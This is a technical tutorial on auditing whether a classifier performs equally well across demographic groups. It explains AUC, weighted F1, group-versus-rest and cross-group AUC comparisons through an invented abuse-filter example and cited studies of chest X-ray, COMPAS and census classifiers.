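# Checking whether a classifier is equally accurate for every group: AUC and weighted F1, each group against the rest

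## What an accuracy parity audit measures

An accuracy parity audit checks whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people. The auditors run the classifier on cases whose true answers they know and compute its performance separately for each group. They then compare each group with everyone else in the data and judge whether the differences are small enough to accept. The main difficulty is that "works equally well" has several exact meanings, and a classifier can pass on one and fail on another.

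A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as messages into abusive and acceptable, or X-rays into diseased and healthy. Its developers designate one class as positive, even if that class is undesirable. In an abuse filter, for example, the positive class is abuse. The program computes a score for each case, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means stronger evidence for the positive class. It labels a case positive if the score is above a cut-off called the threshold. A shared threshold is a single cut-off that the operator uses for every group.

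A classifier's results depend a good deal on the choice of threshold, even when its scores stay the same. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied five thresholds to one set of invented scores. At the highest, 0.568, the classifier found 78% of the positive cases, and 70% of its positive labels were right. At the lowest, 0.280, it found 95% of the positive cases, but only 35% of its positive labels were right.

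### What an overall figure hides

Developers often report one figure for the whole test set, averaged over all cases. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so a filter can do very badly on a small group without much effect on the total. Suppose that 100 of 5,100 messages come from one group, and that the filter labels 4,410 of the other 5,000 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 88.2% if it gets 86 of the 100 right, and still 86.5% if it gets all 100 wrong.

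The best-known real case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. Their overall accuracies were 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Medical software shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87 overall, 0.91 for patients up to age 60 and 0.84 for older patients. They also used a clustering algorithm to form fifteen groups from image features and the classifier's predictions, and accuracy across these groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. This wider range needs some discounting, because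 clustering on the predictions tends to group together images that the classifier labels positive, rightly or wrongly. In the worst group, the classifier labelled nearly everything positive, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labelled only 2% of the other images negative. The gap between age groups, which the overall accuracy hides, doesn't have this problem.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics built on it

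Once the operator fixes a threshold, every case falls into one of the four cells of a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix. For the message filter, a true positive (TP) is an abusive message that the filter flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is an acceptable message that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. The usual metrics are ratios of the counts in these cells. The examples here use 1,000 messages, with 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 90 false positives and 810 true negatives. Baygin and colleagues use the same counts in their worked example.

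| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / all cases | 0.100 |
| True positive rate (also recall, sensitivity) | share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
| False positive rate | share of truly negative cases that it labels positive | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.100 |
| Precision | share of its positive labels that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.471 |
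| Accuracy | share of all its labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.890 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 |

Accuracy is the most natural of these and also the easiest to misread. It is a weighted average of the success rates on the two classes:

accuracy = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

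For the 1,000 messages this gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. The acceptable messages carry 90% of the weight because so few messages are abusive. A useless filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 0.90. Baygin and colleagues give an example in which only 1% of cases are positive, so a rule that always answers "negative" reaches an accuracy of 0.990.

F1 avoids this, because a filter that finds no abuse has an F1 of zero. But F1 does not depend on true negatives, so with 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, it is 0.900 whether the classifier has correctly passed over ten cases or ten thousand. It also depends on which class the developers treat as positive. For one table in the same tutorial, F1 is 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common class. Weighted F1 removes the need to choose by averaging the F1 scores of all classes,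 weighted by each class's number of true cases. It still varies with prevalence, even when the true and false positive rates stay the same.

All these metrics except prevalence depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half.

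AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

The 1,000 messages contain 100 abusive and 900 acceptable ones, which makes 90,000 pairs of one abusive and one acceptable message. An AUC of 0.90 means that the abusive message has the higher score in 81,000 of those pairs, if there are no ties. A classifier that scored at random would have an AUC of about 0.5, and one that scored every abusive message above every acceptable one would have an AUC of 1. AUC measures how well the scores order the cases, but not how many mistakes the classifier makes at the cut-off used in practice. An auditor needs the scores to compute AUC, and vendors do not always supply them. Two of the three services in *Gender Shades* returned only a label.

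### Accuracy parity, narrow and broad

In the narrow sense, a classifier satisfies accuracy parity if the share of correct decisions is the same in every group. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, write this as a condition on any two groups a and b, where Y is the true class and Ŷ is the class that the classifier assigns:

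P(Ŷ = Y | group a) = P(Ŷ = Y | group b)

*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) argues for accuracy parity on the grounds that everyone should get equally reliable predictions. The argument against it is that it treats all mistakes alike. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a bank with four loan applicants, two men and two women, of whom one man and one woman would repay. The bank's classifier approves both men and refuses both women. It is right about half of each sex, so it satisfies accuracy parity, even though it refuses the woman who would have repaid and approves the man who will default.

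In the broad sense, accuracy parity means equal performance across groups on whatever metric the auditors have chosen. In the narrow sense, it means equal error rates. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrow sense and lists "ROC AUC parity", equal AUC in every group, as a separate criterion. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) uses "accuracy" for performance in general and calls the narrow quantity "proportion correct". An audit based on AUC and weighted F1 tests accuracy parity only in the broad sense. Because groups almost never score exactly the same, auditors check whether the difference stays within a tolerance, the largest difference they decided in advance to accept. A common summary is the spread, the highest group value minus the lowest, which *FairReL* (2026), a paper on detecting fake images of faces,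 reports for AUC.

The broad sense is more useful, but the result of the audit then depends heavily on the choice of metric. The X-ray classifier's accuracy was 0.87 for white patients and 0.83 for Black patients, so on the narrow criterion it served Black patients worse. Its true positive rate was 0.43 for white patients and 0.60 for Black patients, so a Black patient with an enlarged heart was considerably more likely to get the right diagnosis. AUC was practically the same, at 0.85 and 0.86. Accuracy and true positive rate were both measured at a threshold of 0.5, while AUC needs no threshold. An auditor who reported only one of the three metrics would reach a different conclusion about which group was worse off, depending on the metric. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUC gap as its main measure because it does not depend on a single threshold.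 That is a reasonable ground, but in the X-ray case the AUC gap would not have shown the difference in missed diagnoses.

Neither sense of accuracy parity requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive. That is a separate condition, demographic parity, which does not depend on the true classes. A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy accuracy parity in both senses but would violate demographic parity if prevalence differed between groups.

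### One class against the rest, one group against the rest

The phrase "one-versus-rest" turns up in such audits with two unrelated meanings, and it is worth giving each its own name.

Class-versus-rest is a way to score a classifier with more than two classes. Suppose the filter sorted messages into abusive, spam and acceptable. The auditor has to choose a positive class before counting true and false positives. She first treats "abusive" as positive, merges spam and acceptable messages into one negative class, and counts the true and false positives and negatives. She then repeats this with "spam" and with "acceptable" as the positive class. These three rounds give the three F1 scores that go into weighted F1.

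Merging classes hides some errors. If the filter mistakes spam for an acceptable message, the error disappears from the round in which "abusive" is positive, because both classes then count as "not abusive". Merging can also change a comparison of groups. Grazioso and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to sort people into three classes by income and education. Its accuracy over the three classes differed between men and women by 0.037. The same predictions gave a difference of 0.016 with the low-income, low-education class against the rest, and 0.125 with the high-income class against the rest. The classifier made more mistakes involving the high-income class for one sex, and more mistakes between the two low-income classes for the other. These largely cancelled in the three-class accuracy, so the difference there was smaller than 0.125.

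The paper concludes that class-versus-rest is an unreliable basis for a fairness audit. This seems right if an auditor checks only one class, but the objection is weaker if the auditor reports every class. With three classes, the three class-versus-rest error rates are enough to work out how many mistakes fall between each pair of classes, though not their direction. With four or more classes, these rates are not enough, and the auditor needs each group's full confusion matrix.

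A group-versus-rest comparison compares a metric for one group with the same metric for everyone else in the test data, and repeats this for each group. The groups here are not the classifier's classes. Bissoto and colleagues made this comparison on X-rays, using the same threshold throughout, and call the rest of the data a group's complement.

An audit of a classifier with several classes compares each class with the rest and each group with the rest. For three groups of users and the three-class filter, the auditor takes group A's messages, scores each class against the other two, and averages the three results into one weighted F1. The auditor then does the same for the messages of everyone outside group A, compares the two scores, and repeats the process for groups B and C.

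### A filter and three groups

An invented dataset can show how the steps of an audit work and where they go wrong. A platform uses a classifier to label messages as abusive or acceptable, with one threshold for all users. The users fall into three groups, A, B and C, which might differ, for instance, in the language they write in. The auditors have 5,100 messages whose true classes are known, including the 1,000 from group B used for the worked values above.

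| Group | Messages | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 (abusive class) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 640 | 160 | 320 | 2,880 | 0.880 | 0.727 | 0.90 |
| B | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 0.890 | 0.593 | 0.90 |
| C | 100 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.84 |

The abuse filter's overall accuracy is 0.882, but that figure doesn't show whether the filter performs worse for any of the three groups. Accuracy is highest for group B and lowest for group C. F1 is highest for group A and lowest, by a wide margin, for group B. Groups A and B tie on AUC, while group C trails by 0.06. Abuse is half as common among group B's messages as among group A's, which by itself lowers F1. Group C has only 20 abusive messages, so one more or one fewer correct flag would change its true positive rate by five percentage points.

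## Choosing the groups and what each is compared with

The abuse filter's results come in three groups because the auditors divided the messages that way. They also had to determine which group each message belongs to and decide whether to compare group C with group A, with all messages outside C, or with the whole test set. These steps come before computing any metric, and they can change the conclusion as much as the choice between accuracy and AUC.

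### Which attributes, and how finely divided

Auditors tend to begin with the attributes that the law protects or that the data record, but performance may vary with other attributes. In the X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, the classifier found 48% of the enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women, so an audit by sex alone would have found almost no difference. It found 59% when the rays passed through the patient from back to front, but only 46% when they passed from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart's outline. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records. They examined fifteen attributes, including insurance, income and housing, because an audit limited to race and sex misses disparities linked to the others.

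Broad categories can conceal differences too. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) give the examples of the US category "Asian Pacific Islander", which groups Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian Americans together, and the residual category "Other", whose members may have little in common. They trained several fairness algorithms on Californian census data and found that the best level of detail varied by algorithm and was hard to predict. For evaluation, they recommend reporting on as many groups as the data distinguish, whatever categories the developers used in training.

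Age raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the bands. A single cut-off at 60, as in the X-ray study, puts people of 62 and 85 in the same group, which could hide a sharp decline in performance at 85. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for changes in performance along a continuous attribute without preset bands.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a badly treated group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population in which race (Black or white) and sex are independent and evenly split. A classifier labels all the Black men and white women positive, and no one else. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, so an audit of either attribute finds equal rates, even though every Black man gets a positive label and no Black woman does.

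The remedy is to audit intersections, which are groups defined by a combination of attributes. Grazioso and colleagues audit every possible combination, but the number grows fast. Two sexes, four age bands and six ethnic categories make 48 groups, many of them tiny. There is also a limit in principle, because one could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it misclassified, as Kearns and colleagues observe. Auditors therefore need to choose the groups for reasons other than the results, and Roy and colleagues specified three intersections in advance.

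To handle tiny groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. For false positives, the share is the group's truly negative cases divided by all cases. Suppose the filter flagged all 80 acceptable messages from group C. The group's false positive rate would exceed the overall rate by 0.88, but its share is only 80 / 5,100, or 0.016, so the weighted gap would be 0.014. A gap of about 0.022 in group A would produce the same figure. The weighting keeps noisy estimates from dominating, but Wang and colleagues object that it plays down the groups that intersectional audits ought to protect. That objection seems decisive to me for an audit, which should warn readers about the uncertainty when a group is too small to measure reliably, rather than shrink its gap.

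### Who assigns the labels

An auditor can rarely observe group membership directly. For race and ethnicity, *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) treats self-reports as the gold standard, but health records often lack them, and the gaps are often not random. A common substitute in the United States is BISG, which uses a person's surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups. The AUC of its estimates is 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

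Wrong group labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a language detector wrongly assigns 5% of group A's messages to group C. Group C then appears to have 300 messages, two thirds of them from A. If the filter does as well on the misplaced messages as on the rest of A's, group C's measured true positive rate rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Everyone else's stays at 0.80, so the measured gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03.

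Wrong labels can also create or widen a gap if the detector and the filter make errors on the same messages. Of the 200 misplaced messages, 40 are abusive. If the filter had missed 24 of those, perhaps because they contain slang that both programs handle badly, group C's true positive rate would appear to be 0.50.

More data would not help in either case. In simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues increased the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, which reduced the random error but not the bias from wrong labels. The random error was still larger than the bias in most of their scenarios, so it is probably the more urgent problem for a very small group. They recommend assuming a range of labelling errors and reporting the range of results. When they did this for a model that predicts osteoporosis, the ranges of the false positive rate overlapped for all four groups under their most pessimistic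 assumptions, so they could not tell which group was worse off.

Missing labels cause errors that are harder to notice, because cases without a label tend to end up in "the rest". Bissoto and colleagues compare the 1,164 images of Black patients in the X-ray test set with the other 21,117 images, 6,064 of which their results list under neither white nor Asian patients. If any of these show Black patients whose race the hospital did not record, they are wrongly counted in the rest. It is safer to make "unknown" its own group and leave it out of the rest.

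### Which cases, and whether to count people or records

The test cases must be new to the classifier, since it may do better on cases it saw in training, and some groups may have more of those. Auditors who search for badly served groups need further data to check what they find, because a search picks out groups that look bad partly by chance. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups with an unusually low or high AUC, and splits each dataset into four equal parts for training, search, significance testing and final evaluation. Bissoto and colleagues formed their clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another.

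It also matters whether the unit is a person or a record. The filter missed six abusive messages from group C. If one person had written five of them, the group's true positive rate without that person would be 14 out of 15, or 0.93, the best of the three groups instead of the worst. Counting messages measures how the filter handles the group's traffic, but finding how many people it serves badly requires counting people. Repeated records from one person also make a sample look larger than it is, and if they appear in both the training and the test data, the classifier may just recognise the person. Bissoto and colleagues count images and say they split the data by image, but don't mention keeping each patient's images together. Their intervals may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

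### Five ways to compare

*Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) breaks a measure of bias into four choices: which groups to pair, which metric to compute for each group, how to compare two values (for instance, by difference or ratio), and how to combine many comparisons into one number. The choice of pairs gets the least attention. The five common designs are listed here with the number of comparisons each requires for k groups.

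| Comparator | What it shows | Comparisons | With 3 groups | With 15 groups | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest | whether a group does worse than everyone else | k | 3 | 15 | another badly served group makes up much of the rest |
| A named reference group | whether a group does worse than one chosen group | k − 1 | 2 | 14 | the reference group is small or badly served |
| The whole population | whether a group departs from the overall figure | k | 3 | 15 | the group makes up much of the population |
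| All pairs | which groups differ from which | k(k − 1)/2 | 3 | 105 | many pairs include a small group |
| Best against worst | how far apart the extremes are | 1 | 1 | 1 | the extremes are small groups, or the middle matters |

With only two groups, the rest is just the other group, so every design except the whole-population one makes the same single comparison. The designs give different accuracy gaps for the filter's three groups.

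| Group | Accuracy | Minus the rest | Minus group A | Minus the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.880 | −0.007 | – | −0.002 |
| B | 0.890 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.008 |
| C | 0.860 | −0.022 | −0.020 | −0.022 |

For groups B and C, the rest is mostly group A, which makes up 98% of the messages outside B and 80% of those outside C. Group A's rest consists of 1,000 messages from B and 100 from C, so A's gap of −0.007 mainly means that A trails B. If B and C were the same size, their combined accuracy would be 0.875 and A would come out slightly ahead of the rest, even though the filter's accuracy on each group had not changed.

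Badly served groups can also mask one another. Suppose the filter labelled 90% of group A's messages correctly but only 80% of B's and C's, and that A had 1,000 messages and B and C had 2,000 each. Two thirds of B's rest would then be group C, so the rest's accuracy would be 0.833. B and C would each trail their rest by only 0.033, though both are 0.10 behind A. Auditors with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass both and flag only A, which would be 0.10 above its rest. With the original group sizes, masking almost disappears, and B would trail its rest by 0.098. Masking is therefore a danger mainly where the well-served group is a minority.

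Despite this, the rest is a reasonable default comparison. Nobody has to choose one group as the norm, and every group is compared in the same way. It is also close to the wording of EU law on indirect discrimination, where, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, the test is whether a practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage "compared with other persons".

Comparing each group with one named reference group suits an audit with a specific concern, such as whether a filter works as well for speakers of a minority language as for speakers of the majority one. *Aequitas* (2018), an audit toolkit, lets the user choose as the reference the largest group, a historically favoured group, or the group with the lowest value of the metric. The last option depends on the results, so the choice of reference is partly due to chance. The reference group is also not compared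 with anything itself, and if the classifier serves it badly, the other groups all look fine. Sometimes there is no natural best group to choose. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) describes a case in which members of group A tend to outscore members of group B, members of B tend to outscore members of C, and members of C tend to outscore members of A.

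**The whole population.** *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) calls the comparison set a "background" and recommends all test cases when the question is whether performance for a group differs from the model's general performance. The trouble is that the group is part of its own background. For accuracy, the effect is exact:

gap to the whole = (1 − group's share of cases) × gap to the rest

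When each group is compared with the whole population, group A, with 78% of the messages, shows only about a fifth of its gap from the rest, while group C, with 2%, shows nearly all of its gap. If the data held only A and C in these proportions, and their scores were 0.020 apart, C would be 0.0195 below the overall figure and A only 0.0005 above it. The whole population is a convenient benchmark for small groups but a poor one for large groups, and Wang and colleagues point out that using it flags minority groups more often.

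**Comparing all pairs** is the only design that shows directly which groups differ from which, and it avoids masking a group's results by pooling it with others. However, the 48 intersections of sex, age and ethnicity would need 1,128 comparisons. Each small group would appear in 47 of them, so chance fluctuations in its results would affect all 47.

**Best against worst.** The spread between the best and worst groups is a single number, 0.030 for the filter's accuracy. It ignores the groups in between, as Wang and colleagues note, so it can be the same whether one group in ten lags or five do. Taking the absolute value also hides which group does better, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of every pairwise gap. The spread can also shrink because the best group got worse. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*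 acknowledges that the size of the AUC gap alone does not show how it arose, and reports the change in AUC beside the change in the gap.

### Group-versus-rest testing on chest X-rays

The study by Bissoto and colleagues is a good model of the group-versus-rest design. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and kept a tenth for testing. Seventeen of the groups they examined came from recorded attributes such as age, race and type of image, and the other 15 were their clusters of 223 to 4,354 images each. For each group, and for all images outside it, they computed accuracy, the true positive rate, specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and AUC.

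For the three rates they used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the standard error it would have if the true rates were equal. For example, the filter's true positive rate is 0.70 on group C's 20 abusive messages and 0.80 on the 900 outside the group. The standard error is 0.091, so z is −1.1, which chance could easily produce. AUC is not a simple proportion, so for AUC they used DeLong's method, which estimates the standard error from the scores. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

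| Metric | Clusters that differed significantly from the rest (of 15) | Recorded groups that did (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 7 | 6 |
| Specificity | 10 | – |
| AUC | 1 | 0 |

The 11 accuracy gaps are less alarming than they look because accuracy depends on prevalence, which ranged from 8% to 61% across the clusters. Differences in prevalence do not by themselves explain gaps in true positive rate or specificity. The only AUC gap, 0.188, was in the cluster where nearly all images received a positive label. Choosing images by their scores narrows the range of scores, which by itself tends to lower AUC, so the clustering may account for much of this gap.

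The other 14 results don't show that AUC was equal either. In one cluster, where heavy men were common, AUC was 0.77, compared with about 0.86 overall, and the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. The AUC difference was not statistically significant. Roy and colleagues point out that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the auditors may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and that the printed output is the same in each case.

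### What the software does by default

Many auditors use their software's default comparator instead of choosing one. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the documentation for its Guardian AI package, describes a default that takes the difference between each group and the rest, then returns the mean over all groups. Users can change both settings. For the filter's error rates, the default gives 0.013, less than half the spread of 0.030.

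The mean disparity is a doubtful default when there are many groups, because it can be small even when one group is much worse off, and it doesn't identify that group. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized groups have an accuracy of 0.90 and the tenth has 0.70. The tenth scores 0.20 below the rest and each of the others scores 0.022 above the rest, so the mean disparity is 0.04. Adding more groups with an accuracy of 0.90 would lower it further.

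Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that IBM's AI Fairness 360 coded race as White and Non-White for the many algorithms that accept only two groups, so White was the only group compared with everyone else. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found few papers with a practical method for many groups. These reported the largest deviation from the average, the mean deviation, or some comparison of the highest and lowest values. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), the most common practice in speech technology is to list each group's result without combining them. This at least lets readers make their own comparisons.

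### What to write down before seeing results

The filter's three accuracies can yield a headline gap of 0.030 (the spread), 0.022 (the largest gap to the rest) or 0.013 (Oracle's mean). Auditors who choose after seeing the results can pick whichever suits them, perhaps without noticing. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not prescribe a metric. They want developers to document the choice. A plan for the filter might look like this.

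| Decision | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|
| Attribute and categories | the user's main language, in three categories, with no intersections |
| Source of labels | the user's own choice in the account settings |
| Missing labels | a separate "unknown" group, outside every group's rest |
| Unit | the message, with a second count by sender |
| Test data | recent messages from senders who do not appear in the training data |
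| Comparator | each group against the rest, at the shared threshold |
| Summary | all three gaps with their signs, and the spread |
| Groups too small to judge | any group below a stated number of abusive messages |

The last entry refers to abusive messages because, as Roy and colleagues explain, the number of positives in the smaller group limits any comparison of true positive rates. For group C that number is 20, not 100. Later audits should also use the same plan. *CIFA* (2026), a procedure for auditing face-analysis software, keeps the same group definitions when auditors recheck repaired software, so they can see whether results have improved for the worst-served groups and whether new gaps have appeared elsewhere.

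## Computing AUC for each group

The filter's audit plan requires an AUC for each group and another for everyone outside it. A group's AUC is easy to misread because it depends only on how the group's own cases rank against one another, whereas the operator applies one threshold to all cases.

### Counting ranks

Group A has 800 abusive and 3,200 acceptable messages, so finding its AUC by checking every pair would take 2,560,000 comparisons. Sorting the messages gives the same answer with much less work:

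1. Take only the group's own cases and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Cases with equal scores share the average of their positions.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive cases, and call the sum R.
4. With P positive and N negative cases, compute the AUC from this formula:

AUC = (R − P(P + 1)/2) / (P × N)

Suppose a group has ten messages. The four abusive ones score 0.91, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.35, and the six acceptable ones score 0.60, 0.42, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08. Counting up from the lowest score, the abusive messages have ranks 10, 9, 7.5 and 5. The 7.5 is the average of positions 7 and 8, which the two messages at 0.60 share. These ranks sum to R = 31.5. Subtracting 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 leaves 21.5, and dividing by the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of abusive and acceptable messages gives an AUC of 0.896.

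The subtraction is needed because a positive case's rank also counts the case itself and any positives below it. Those extra counts add up to P(P + 1)/2 whatever the scores are. Subtracting them leaves the number of times a positive case scored higher than a negative one, counting each tie as half. Statisticians call this the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney estimator, and Roy and colleagues use it for each group in their audit of patient records.

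Group C has 20 abusive and 80 acceptable messages, which make 1,600 pairs, and its AUC of 0.84 means the filter ordered 1,344 of them correctly. Each abusive message belongs to 80 pairs, or 5% of the total, so changing one abusive message's score can move the group's AUC by up to 0.05. That is nearly as much as the 0.06 by which group C trails the others. DeLong's method gives a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty from having so few messages.

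An auditor who has predicted labels but no scores can enter the labels into the formula as scores of 0 and 1. Because so many of these scores are tied, the formula reduces to the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, which is not the AUC of the underlying scores. For group A, this average is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, while the AUC from its scores is 0.90.

AUC also differs from accuracy in that it can't be computed for a single case. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes measures that auditors can compute for one observation from those, like AUC, that are defined only for pairs. Each message is classified correctly or incorrectly, so a group's accuracy is an average over its messages. AUC is based on pairs of messages, and a pair from two different groups doesn't count toward either group's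 AUC.

### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to every score in a group leaves the group's AUC unchanged, as does any other transformation that keeps its cases in the same order. But if a classifier in effect applies such a transformation to only one group, that group's cases move up or down relative to everyone else's.

Suppose the scores in each class of each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. (These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes no difference to the ranking.) In group 1 the negative cases average 0 and the positive cases average 1.81. In group 2 every score is one standard deviation higher. The AUC for normal scores has a simple formula, in which Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z:

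AUC = Φ((mean of positives − mean of negatives) / √(variance of positives + variance of negatives))

Both groups have an AUC of Φ(1.81 / 1.41) = 0.90. The operator sets a shared threshold at 0.91, midway between group 1's two classes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of negative cases | 0 | 1 |
| Mean score of positive cases | 1.81 | 2.81 |
| Within-group AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate at 0.91 | 18% | 54% |
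| True positive rate at 0.91 | 82% | 97% |

If this were an abuse filter, it would flag more than half of group 2's acceptable messages and fewer than a fifth of group 1's. It would also miss 3% of the abuse in group 2 and 18% in group 1. An audit that used only within-group AUC would find no difference between the groups.

### How a group's cases rank against everyone else's

The shift shows up once the pairs include cases from both groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group AUC for this purpose and called it xAUC:

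xAUC(a, b) = probability that a random positive from group a scores higher than a random negative from group b

The order of the groups matters. In the example, a positive case from group 2 outscores a negative case from group 1 with probability Φ(2.81 / 1.41), or about 0.98, but a positive case from group 1 outscores a negative case from group 2 with probability Φ(0.81 / 1.41), or about 0.72. To compute these values from data, the auditor counts pairs as before, but takes the positives from one group and the negatives from the other. Kallus and Zhou measure the disparity as the difference between the two values, here 0.26.

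Kallus and Zhou's main example concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, had reported that the program's true and false positive rates differed by race. The company behind COMPAS replied, among other things, that the program's within-group AUCs were equal. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the 6,167 records from that dispute. They treated not reoffending within two years as the positive class and violent reoffending as the negative class.

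The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which appears to favour Black defendants. The cross-group values favoured white defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were ranked as lower risk than white reoffenders in only 60.4% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend were ranked as lower risk than Black reoffenders in 81.3%. The standard errors were about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap. A different learning algorithm gave nearly the same figures.

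Their heart-disease data, from the Framingham study, come closer to the invented example. The within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. Men who developed heart disease outranked women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, but women who developed it outranked men who did not in 73.7%. A clinic that offered preventive care in order of score would be more likely to pass over women who needed it than men who did.

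A cross-group gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, however. If positive cases really are more common in one group, a score that estimates risk accurately will often be higher for that group's members, including those who turn out negative. The COMPAS model was well calibrated for both races, meaning its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies, yet it had a cross-group gap of 0.21. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling such a gap wrong when prevalence differs assumes that a random innocent person from each group should face a similar risk of being misranked.

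They also tested how much closing the gap would lower overall AUC. Transforming one group's scores without changing the order within the group brought the two COMPAS values to 0.724 and 0.716, and overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. That drop seems modest, but the transformation changes how people in different groups rank against each other, so it amounts to a policy decision rather than a technical correction.

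### Each group against the rest

The number of cross-group AUCs grows quickly with the number of groups, from six for three groups to 210 for fifteen. Comparing each group with the rest reduces this to two per group. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) developed this design for programs that detect toxic comments. Such programs had learned to associate words like "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity because people often use them in attacks. A group consists of the comments that mention a particular identity, and the "background" is the rest of the data. Each group has three AUCs.

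| Metric | Positive cases from | Negative cases from | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the classifier separates the group's own cases poorly |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the rest | the group | the group's negatives score too high, so expect false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the rest | the group's positives score too low, so expect false negatives |

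Subgroup AUC is another name for within-group AUC, while BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are cross-group AUCs between the group and the rest. In the shifted example, group 2 has a BPSN AUC of 0.72 and a BNSP AUC of 0.98, so its problem is false positives. Group 1 has these values swapped, which points to missed positives. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) defines the same two cross-group AUCs for medical models. It warns that comparing only within-group AUCs can mislead about both a model's quality and its fairness.

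The filter had the same false positive rate for group C as for the other groups, 10%, but a lower true positive rate. Group C's acceptable messages therefore probably score much like everyone else's, while its abusive messages score lower. If so, its BPSN AUC should be close to the AUC within the rest, about 0.90, and its BNSP AUC should be close to the AUC within group C, 0.84. An auditor who found this pattern would look for kinds of abuse that the filter doesn't recognise in group C's language.

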